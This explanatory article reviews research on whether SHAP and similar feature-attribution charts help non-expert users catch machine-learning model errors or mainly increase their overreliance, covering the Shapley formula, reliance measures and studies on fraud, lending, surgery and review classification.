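# Do SHAP and similar explanation tools help non-experts catch model errors, or only make them more confident?

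## What a SHAP explanation shows and how error-catching is measured

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each input to the model (a "feature", such as an applicant's income or a patient's age) a number showing how much that input pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a family of feature-attribution methods that compute these numbers with a rule from game theory. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists feature attributions among the most common explanations of already trained models and gives SHAP and LIME, a slightly older method, as well-known examples.

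In fraud detection, lending and health care, a person usually reviews a model's output before making the final decision, and typically has limited time to do so (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*; XAI stands for explainable AI). Explanations are meant to help that person notice when the model gave a high score for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) illustrated this in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, with a doctor reviewing a flu prediction. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor already knows enough about flu to judge whether these are sensible reasons for the diagnosis.

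Researchers disagree about whether a SHAP chart helps people spot wrong predictions, mostly makes predictions more persuasive, or adds little to the prediction alone.

The answer may also depend on who reads the explanation. A non-expert here is anyone without machine-learning training, which includes both lay users and domain experts. Lay users also have no professional knowledge of the task, such as online volunteers who judge loan applications for a small fee. Domain experts, such as clinicians and fraud analysts, do the task for a living and can compare the explanation with what they know. Most of the evidence comes from lay users. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used lay users or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Studies set in a professional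 environment can also have a mixed pool. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, had 37 participants, of whom five were professional fraud analysts and many others knew machine learning well.

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model. A loan officer who doubts one score faces the first decision, and a bank comparing two scoring models before buying one faces the second. Charts could help the bank choose a model without helping the loan officer judge a score, so evidence about choosing models does not show whether people catch individual errors.

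### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the players who produced it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, treat the features as the players and the gap between the prediction and a baseline as the total. For a model with $d$ features, which together form the set $F$, the contribution of feature $i$ is

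$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ runs over every subset of the other features, including the empty one, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is how much the expected output changes when feature $i$ is added to those already known. The fraction in front is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when features are revealed one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in expected output from adding feature $i$, taken over all possible orders.

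$v(S)$ is hard to compute because most models cannot run with inputs missing. Software typically fills the gaps with substitute values, often drawn from other cases in the data, runs the model many times and averages the outputs. Several versions of SHAP exist because the substitutes can be chosen in more than one defensible way. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so beyond a handful of features the software estimates the sum from a sample of subsets.

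In an invented example of the calculation, a model uses income and missed payments to predict the risk that a loan applicant will default. The expected risk is 0.20 when neither feature is known (the baseline), 0.25 when only income is known, and 0.50 when only missed payments are known. When both are known, the model predicts a risk of 0.65. The two features can be added in two orders, and each order gets a weight of one half.

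| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then missed payments | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 | 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments, then income | 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Income gets 0.10 and missed payments get 0.35. Together they make 0.45, which is exactly 0.65 minus 0.20. This always happens, because every order starts at the baseline and ends at the prediction, and the steps in between have to cover the distance:

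$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

where $f(x)$ is the prediction for the case in hand. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also proved a uniqueness result: among explanations that simply add up one number per feature, Shapley values are the only ones that have local accuracy, give nothing to a missing feature, and never lower a feature's number when the model changes so that the feature matters more.

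In the table, income alone would raise the risk by 0.05 and missed payments alone by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.45, which is 0.10 more than the sum. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination (perhaps a low income matters more for someone who already misses payments), and the Shapley rule splits it evenly, 0.05 to each. A user who sees only the final values, 0.10 for income and 0.35 for missed payments, cannot tell that there was a combination effect.

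"Local accuracy" means that the contributions add up to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model predicted that the applicant would default and the applicant repaid in full, the contributions would still add up exactly.

### What the user sees

Most users see a bar chart with one bar per feature, not the formula. The length of each bar shows the size of the feature's contribution, and its direction or colour shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. The loan applicant's chart would have a long bar for missed payments and a short one for income, both on the side of higher risk.

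The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues built to resemble professional risk tools shows reviewers more than SHAP values. It displays a risk score between 0 and 1, the score's percentile, and a plot of the distribution of scores across the dataset. A horizontal bar chart shows the four features with the largest contributions in either direction. Below it are "reason codes", short sentences generated from the SHAP values, such as "Age value of 70 is high". A separate panel contains the raw data of the case. The reviewer then chooses "risk" or "no risk", rates their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marks the explanation as clear or confusing.

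The fraud dataset in that study has 54 features, and their contributions together add up to the gap between the score and the baseline. The four bars shown need not add up to that gap, so a user cannot check the arithmetic from the chart or see how much of the score the hidden features account for.

LIME usually produces a similar-looking chart but calculates it differently. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not recover the Shapley values, so its bars need not add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

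### Counting the errors that people catch

The basic measures compare what the user did with whether the model was right. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and is usually measured as the share of wrong predictions that the user accepts. Underreliance means rejecting the model when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace both ideas to work from 1997 on the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation, and stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling or an attitude. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is one possible cause of overreliance, but a person can also check carefully and still miss the error.

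Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as one common definition but cautions that the literature has not defined the term well. The term is hard to define partly because it covers two abilities, and an explanation can improve one while damaging the other.

In a hypothetical example, a user works through 100 yes-or-no cases with a model that gets 80 right. Without explanations, the user follows 70 of the 80 right predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. With explanations, the user follows 78 of the right predictions and 17 of the wrong ones.

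| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed, of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong predictions followed, of 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Model errors caught | 8 | 3 |
| Correct final answers, of 100 | 78 | 81 |
| Underreliance | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 85% |

Accuracy rose by three points, but error-catching fell by more than half. In both columns, the user agrees with the model most of the time, and the explanation increased agreement from 82 cases to 95. Because the model is usually right, agreeing with it more often usually raises accuracy.

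The same thing in symbols: if the model is right in a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases, and the user has overreliance $O$ and underreliance $U$, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,(1-U)+(1-p)\,(1-O)$$

With $p=0.8$, cutting underreliance by one percentage point raises accuracy four times as much as cutting overreliance by one point. This ratio grows as the model gets more accurate. If the model were right 95 times in 100 and the user's rates of underreliance and overreliance stayed as in the table, explanations would raise accuracy from about 85% to about 93%, but the user would still catch fewer errors than without them. In the original example, a user who accepted every prediction would catch no errors but still get 80 answers right, more than the more sceptical user in the left-hand column.

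Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, it prevents eight needless rejections of correct predictions but lets through five more errors. If a missed error does more than 1.6 times as much harm as a needless rejection, the user does more harm with the explanation than without it, even though accuracy improves. In medicine or fraud detection, the ratio could easily be much higher.

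*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern in an experiment that used explanations written in sentences instead of SHAP charts. Adding them raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. That difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20), and the data are consistent with anything from a moderate fall in error-catching to a small rise. There is no sign that the overall gain came from people catching more errors, and the paper cautions against treating that gain as evidence that participants could better tell good advice from bad.

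Experiments still report accuracy most often. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance. These were the more careful studies, since the review included only those with an objective measure of appropriate reliance and excluded several that measured only accuracy, agreement or changes of mind.

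### Why the comparison group must see the prediction

The left-hand column of the table is a prediction-only condition, in which users see the model's prediction but no explanation. An experiment needs this group to isolate the effect of the explanation. If one group works alone and another gets predictions with SHAP charts, any difference between them combines the effect of the chart with the effect of seeing the prediction, which can change people's answers a lot on its own.

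Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested three conditions. Online participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. Eighteen people worked alone and got 46% right. Nineteen saw a simulated AI's recommendation and got 68%. Sixty-five saw the recommendation with an explanation and got 74%. The recommendation-only group shows that 22 points of the 28-point gain came from the recommendation and six from the explanation, which comparing only the first and last groups could not have shown.

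The six-point difference was statistically significant, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same main results, so the explanations had some real benefit. But the simulated AI was right in 75% of cases, so people who agreed with it every time would have done about as well as the group with explanations. The accuracy figures alone cannot show whether that group did better because it caught more errors or because it agreed with the AI more often. The explanations were also not feature attributions like SHAP's. One type showed similar meals for which the AI had fat-content data, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

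A good prediction-only condition removes the explanation and keeps everything else the same, including the cases, the model, its mistakes and the screen layout. To do this, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave each participant a random mix of cases with and without explanations on the same interface, and then adjusted statistically for case difficulty and participant experience.

### What a first answer adds

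Measures of overreliance count every wrong prediction a user accepts, whether the user abandoned a correct answer after seeing the prediction or would have made the same mistake without it. The count therefore can't show whether the model caused the mistake.

Most recent experiments therefore ask for an answer twice. The participant answers alone, sees the model's advice, then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this design. Collecting both answers allows two finer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas. Among cases where the participant was right at first and the model was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the participant kept the right answer. Among cases where the participant was wrong at first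 and the model was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the participant switched to the model's answer.

Suppose the user's own first answer was right for 10 of the 20 wrong predictions in the example. Without explanations, the user kept eight of those 10 answers, so relative self-reliance was 80%. Overreliance was 60% because the user accepted 12 of the 20 wrong predictions, but the user would have made 10 of those errors alone. With explanations, the user kept only three of the 10 right answers, so relative self-reliance fell to 30%. The five extra errors were all cases in which the user gave up a right answer.

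The finer measures also omit some cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred when the user's first answer already matches the advice, and such cases are left out of the calculation. But an explanation could help in these cases if the user starts out agreeing with a wrong prediction, sees an absurd reason in the chart and changes their mind. The plain count of errors caught includes this correction and relative self-reliance does not, which is a good reason to report both.

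Asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's may also change how much they rely on the model. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to commit to an answer first. A fraud analyst whose screen opens with a risk score sees the score before forming a judgment, so two-step experiments may understate how much people overrely on models at work.

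When the answer is a number instead of yes or no, researchers often use weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves from their first answer towards the model's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Someone who first puts the loan applicant's risk at 0.30, sees the model's 0.65 and settles on 0.51 has moved 0.21 across a gap of 0.35, for a weight of 0.6. The weight measures only the model's influence on the person, regardless of whether its advice was good. To measure error-catching, researchers have to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice.

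### Why a trust questionnaire cannot stand in for behaviour

Confidence and trust should be measured separately from accuracy and error-catching. Confidence is calibrated when it is high on a user's right answers and low on their wrong ones. Average confidence can't show whether this is the case. If a user in the right-hand column of the table reported 81% confidence on all 100 answers, their average confidence would match their accuracy, but the reports would not help identify the 19 wrong answers. An increase in confidence is an improvement only if it occurs mainly on right answers.

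Trust is about the system rather than one's own answer, and experiments usually measure it by asking participants how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this AI". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and intention to rely also followed the AI's recommendations more often, but the correlation of 0.425 leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People also follow advice for reasons other than trust, including saving time and reducing workload, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

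Even a stronger correlation would not make the questionnaire a good measure of error-catching, because in that study it predicted agreement with the AI. In the 100-case example, agreement rose from 82 to 95 while the number of caught errors fell from eight to three, so a trust scale that predicted agreement perfectly would have shown an improvement.

Buçinca and colleagues showed each person in the explanation group two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 65% chose the ingredient version as the one they trusted more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. This is direct evidence that trust ratings can favor the explanation with which people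 catch fewer errors, though the comparison involved only 65 people and did not include a bare prediction. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) also found a trade-off between how much people trusted and preferred a system and how well they performed with it.

The ratings also changed with the task. In a separate experiment with 183 participants, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict what the AI would decide instead of making the decision themselves. This time, participants gave the similar-meal explanations the higher trust score. The researchers think this is probably because predicting the AI's answer requires people to study the explanation, whereas people who only have to judge the meal can skim it and accept the recommendation.

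Asking people whether they understood the explanation has a similar problem. Baer and colleagues gave 200 participants charts with highlighted regions, made to look like feature attributions, and asked them to predict a simulated AI's decisions. Depending on the group, the highlights had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with what the AI had really used. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked how well they predicted only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. This was an exploratory analysis, and predicting a model's decisions is not the same as catching its errors. Still, someone looking at a SHAP chart at work has no way of knowing how correct it is.

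## The case that explanations help users catch errors

A model learns patterns from more cases than any person could review, but some of those patterns are accidents of the data. Users often know which patterns make sense. The argument for feature attribution is that it lets them apply that knowledge by showing which inputs the model relied on. If one of those inputs should not matter, the user has a reason to doubt the prediction.

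Ribeiro and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict, in both the training data and the data used to check the model. The model would therefore look accurate to anyone who saw only its predictions. If they also saw explanations that listed "patient ID" among the reasons, they would know that something had gone wrong, because ID numbers have no bearing on health.

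An explanation can help a user catch an error only if it accurately shows what the model used, in a form the user can understand. The user also needs relevant knowledge that the model lacks, and the error has to come from a reason that looks wrong. Finally, the user has to compare the explanation with what they know, even though accepting the prediction is quicker.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the argument with simulated users. They marked a random quarter of the inputs as untrustworthy and assumed that users would recognise them. The simulated users then distrusted any prediction that, according to the explanation, would change without those inputs. Their judgments matched the model's real dependence on the untrustworthy inputs better with LIME than with three other methods. This suggests that LIME gives enough information to judge a prediction if the user already knows which inputs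 are untrustworthy, but the simulation could not show whether real people know this.

A model can also make an error for a sensible reason. In another example from Ribeiro and colleagues, an image model labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They say this kind of explanation increases trust in the model even though its top answer is wrong, because it shows that the model is not behaving unreasonably. That may be the right conclusion for someone deciding whether to use the model, but it does not help someone who has to decide whether this guitar is electric.

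### Huskies, wolves and newsgroup posts

In the best-known experiment in favour of explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

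Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight were right, and the two errors were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to three, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

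This is a large change, but these students don't count as non-experts. All had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, and Ribeiro and colleagues recruited them because the task requires some familiarity with misleading correlations. The students first answered after seeing the predictions without explanations, which gives a rough comparison. But everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the change could have come from looking at the photographs twice. The questions were also about the model as a whole, so the students didn't have to find individual wrong predictions.

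Later work questioned the explanations themselves. For photographs, LIME makes its altered copies by covering parts of the image, and *LIMEtree* (2020) found that the result for a husky photograph depended on the colour of the cover. Filling a snowy patch with its own average colour leaves it off-white, so it still looks like snow and the classifier's output may barely change. *LIMEtree* therefore questions whether snow mattered for that photograph in the way Ribeiro and colleagues suggested. This matters less for the experiment with students, because the classifier's answers on the 60 other photographs had already shown that it depended on snow, but users of an ordinary model have no such independent check.

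Ribeiro and colleagues tested lay users on choosing between two models that sorted online newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The first model was trained on the raw posts and relied on accidental clues, including the message-header word "Posting", which appeared almost only in the atheism posts. The second was trained on posts from which the researchers had removed many such clues. The first model scored higher on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new set of web pages about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

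Crowd workers compared explanations from the two models side by side, with 100 people in each condition, and were good at picking the model that did better on the web pages. But every condition included explanations, so the experiment shows only that some explanation methods work better than others. The claim that explanations are better than none assumes that people would otherwise have relied on the misleading accuracy scores.

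In a related experiment, crowd workers read explanations from the worse model and marked words that it should ignore. The researchers retrained the model without those words and repeated this over three rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved. The workers also agreed on which words to remove. With the better method of choosing which posts to show, they removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers picked 174 of them.

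This is good evidence that lay users can recognise an obviously bad reason. Most people know that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. The workers were also looking for faults, and they saw ten explanations per round. A loan officer sees one chart for one applicant, and its bars are likely to show plausible reasons for a credit decision, such as income and missed payments.

### Anaesthesiologists with a risk score

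*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017 preprint, published in a journal in 2018) tested feature attribution with domain experts. The system, Prescience, predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, using records from more than 50,000 operations. It shows the odds of hypoxaemia compared with normal and the factors behind them. In one example, the odds are 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplies them by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2.

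Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia. Each had help from Prescience on about half of the cases. The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Prediction task | Anaesthesiologists alone | With prediction and explanation | Prescience alone |
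|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery: hypoxaemia at any point (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery: hypoxaemia in the next five minutes (523 cases) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthesiologists improved a lot, but no condition showed them the risk figure without the explanation, so the figure alone might account for the gain. In both tasks, an anaesthesiologist who copied the figure would have done better than the group did with the explanation. Lundberg and colleagues point out that when the anaesthesiologists moved their estimates away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If they had been good at catching the model's errors, those changes would have been right more often than wrong.

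In surgery, explanations may also show the anaesthesiologist what to change. If a low volume of air per breath is raising the risk, the anaesthesiologist can increase it. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that 20% of the predicted risk comes from drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control. Explanations could help in this way even when the model is right, but an experiment with recorded operations could not measure this benefit.

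### Detecting fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, included a prediction-only condition. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a model that was right 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The feature attribution was a heatmap of the ten words with the most weight in the model, with darker shading for more weight.

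| What the workers saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap raised accuracy by 10.6 points over the prediction alone. This is a real benefit of the explanation, but the figures suggest that it came from agreeing with the model more often. Workers with the heatmap followed 78.7% of the predictions. Following a right prediction raises both agreement and accuracy. Following a wrong one raises only agreement, and rejecting a wrong one raises only accuracy. With 13% of predictions wrong and overreliance $O$, this gives

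$$\text{agreement}-\text{accuracy}=0.13\,O-0.13\,(1-O)=0.13\,(2O-1)$$

The left side is 0.787 − 0.725 = 0.062, so $O$ is about 0.74, which means workers with the heatmap accepted about 74% of the wrong predictions.

Workers who saw only the prediction got 61.9% right and followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they can have accepted at most about 66% of the wrong predictions. The heatmap therefore probably increased overreliance by at least eight percentage points, even though it improved accuracy. The size of the increase is uncertain because each group's acceptance rate is based on only about 208 judgments of wrong predictions.

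Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded random words. Workers followed the model significantly more often with this heatmap than with the prediction alone, but less often than with the real heatmap (73.4% against 78.7%). The real heatmap's content therefore had some effect. But workers had little chance of using that content to find errors, because they could not tell genuine reviews from fake ones on their own.

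### When checking is worth the effort

By 2022, several experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happened because the explanations did not make checking easier. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against the benefits, and accept the prediction when checking is not worth the effort.

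A simple version of the argument in symbols: suppose the model is right with probability $p$, a user who checks is right with probability $q$, a right answer is worth $B$ to the user, and checking costs effort $c$. Checking is worthwhile when

$$(q-p)\,B>c$$

If the model is right 80% of the time, checking raises accuracy to 95%, and a right answer earns 10 cents, then checking is worth at most 1.5 cents of effort. An explanation can change the decision whether to check by making checking easier (a lower $c$) or more effective (a higher $q$). An explanation that takes as much effort to read as doing the task has little effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains many of the earlier results. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the AI's list of ingredients meant estimating the calories of each ingredient and adding them up.

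They tested the argument in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. One study compared the AI's prediction alone with the prediction plus an explanation. In easy mazes, participants overrelied on the AI equally in both conditions, as in the earlier experiments. In harder mazes, they overrelied less when they had the explanation. Two more studies found that this reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. In another, overreliance fell when participants earned more for correct answers. The last study measured how much money the explanations were worth to participants, who valued them more when the mazes were hard and the explanations easy to understand.

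These studies are the strongest evidence that explanations help, because they measured overreliance directly and included a condition in which participants saw the model's prediction without an explanation. They also show that overreliance depends on incentives and effort.

A SHAP chart, however, doesn't let people verify an answer as a highlighted path through a maze does. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and anyone can see this without solving the maze. A long bar for missed payments doesn't prove that the applicant will default. To check the prediction, the loan officer still has to judge the applicant, which is the original task. By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a SHAP chart should then do little to reduce overreliance.

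The argument works better for SHAP when the error is in the data. Suppose a clerk left a zero off an applicant's income, and income has the longest bar on the chart. The chart shows the loan officer where to look, so they can compare that one number with the payslip instead of checking the whole application, which matters most when time is short.

### Learning the limits of one's own judgment

Explanations might also help people judge their own ability. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested this with 149 German real estate agents. Each agent predicted the listing prices of four apartments and could let an AI make any of the predictions instead. Before starting, one group saw SHAP plots of how each feature, such as living space, generally affected the AI's price, while the other group got no explanation. Neither group saw the AI's price for an apartment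 before deciding whether to use it.

Agents who saw the plots were less confident. They expected to get 43.7% of prices right (within 10% of the listing price), compared with 54.2% in the other group. Both groups did far worse than they expected, but average overconfidence was 29.3 percentage points among agents who saw the plots, compared with 43.3 in the other group. Their own pricing was not significantly better, but they handed over 54% of the apartments instead of 41%, and the average error across all apartments was about €184,000 instead of about €335,000. Handing over every apartment would have reduced the error further, to about €114,000.

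A second experiment, in April 2025, asked people working in finance and insurance to predict whether borrowers would repay 30 loans. The SHAP plots reduced average overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2 and raised the accuracy of the final predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%. With the plots, people were 5.2 points more confident on loans that most people judge correctly than on harder ones, compared with 2.3 points without them. That is an improvement, but accuracy on the two kinds of loan had differed by 34 points in an earlier test, so people still had only a weak sense of which loans they would get wrong.

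Confidence fell mainly among people who thought the AI's reasoning differed from their own. They noticed a mismatch, which is how explanations are supposed to help users catch errors, but they took it as a sign that their own judgment was at fault. This helped when they were deciding whether to hand a case to a more accurate AI, but the same reaction would lead someone reviewing a wrong prediction to accept it. The experiments could not test this, because participants did not see the AI's predictions for their cases until the end. *Knowing (Not) to Know* also describes earlier research on explanations and task performance as mixed, with improvements in some studies, negligible effects in others and declines in others.

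### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act relies partly on the idea that explanations help people oversee AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the available "interpretation tools and methods". Providers must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias and to override the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act.

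Article 14 does not require SHAP or any other particular method, although *Knowing (Not) to Know* notes that researchers often call SHAP a promising way to meet the Act's explainability requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

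## The case that explanations mainly persuade

An explanation helps someone catch an error only if they compare it with what they know. On the persuasion view, most users don't make this comparison. They take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, so they accept its predictions more often, whether those predictions are right or wrong.

When a model is accurate, persuading people to follow it usually makes their decisions more accurate, even though they catch fewer of its errors, as in the earlier 100-case example. Persuasion alone can therefore look like a benefit unless researchers count the model's wrong predictions separately.

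The view also implies that an explanation with no content should persuade people about as well as a real one, and that irrelevant detail should make a model more convincing.

### Agreement with right and wrong predictions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in each of several earlier experiments, including those on hotel reviews, photographed meals and surgery, the AI alone did better than people with its help. People could therefore improve just by deferring to it, so the team picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unassisted person.

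The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each condition. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and unassisted people had scored 87% and 85% in pilot tests. The third task was 20 multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. Participants found out after each answer whether they were right. They earned money for right answers and, on the reviews, a bonus for passing 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

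One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. Comparing the second group with the rest measures what an explanation adds to a prediction with a confidence score, rather than to a prediction alone.

| Type of explanation | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| One-sided | Evidence for the AI's answer |
| Two-sided | Evidence for the AI's answer and for the next most likely one |
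| Adaptive | One-sided when the AI was confident, two-sided when it was not |

The evidence for the reviews was highlighted text, selected by LIME for some groups and by a researcher for others. The evidence for the law-school questions was a written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence got 89%, and people who also saw LIME highlights of only the words supporting that prediction got 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy in any task compared with showing just the prediction and confidence.

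This flat average combined two opposite changes. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, one-sided explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A pilot on beer reviews, with 50 people per condition, had shown the same pattern. When a question has only two possible answers, lower accuracy on the AI's errors means that people accepted more of them. Each participant saw 42 right predictions and eight wrong ones. Someone who followed one more right prediction and one more wrong one would have the same total score, but their overreliance would be 12.5 percentage points higher.

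Book reviews were an exception, where one-sided highlights improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy, so participants noticed them and stopped relying on it. About 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the law-school questions.

The evidence against feature attribution is weaker than the overall finding suggests. Only two tasks used LIME highlights, since the law-school explanations were written arguments. Overreliance rose in one and fell in the other, and the paper gives no significance tests for this split. The exception also suggests that explanations persuade less when users can judge the case themselves, as domain experts often can.

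A SHAP chart usually has bars in both directions, so it is closer to the two-sided explanation. In the pilot, two-sided highlights increased overreliance less than one-sided ones, probably because the evidence against the AI's answer made people consider the alternative. But in the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types.

Participants' written comments give some support to the idea that few people examine the AI's reasons. In a sample of comments from the groups that saw explanations, 42% mentioned using the explanation, but only 5% mentioned using it to check the AI's reasoning. One participant who did check wrote that the AI sometimes focused on the wrong points, which made them cautious. Others may have checked without mentioning it.

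A more recent experiment used explanations closer to SHAP's. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) gave 200 online participants an AI's help in sorting items by price. Some also saw feature-based explanations of each prediction. The direct effect of the explanations was to make people less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But the explanations also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to attribute more responsibility to it, and both of these made such switches more likely.

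The overall effect is the sum of these parts:

$$\text{total effect}=\text{direct effect}+\text{effect through trust}+\text{effect through responsibility}$$

In an invented example, explanations directly reduce harmful changes of mind by six percentage points but add five through trust and four through responsibility, for a net increase of three points. If the direct reduction were ten points, the explanations would instead produce a net decrease of one point. An interface that kept the direct effect without increasing trust would therefore be better than a chart that reassures people or no chart.

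The explanations had no comparable effects on helpful changes of mind, in which someone drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one. This is evidence against the idea that extra trust at least helps people accept good advice. The evidence that trust causes changes of mind is weaker, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who saw explanations but could not randomly assign who trusted the AI, and people who trust it more may differ in other ways.

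### Whether the content matters

The idea that any reason will do has a well-known precedent in psychology. Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask people at a library copy machine to let the researcher go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Nearly as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copy machine.

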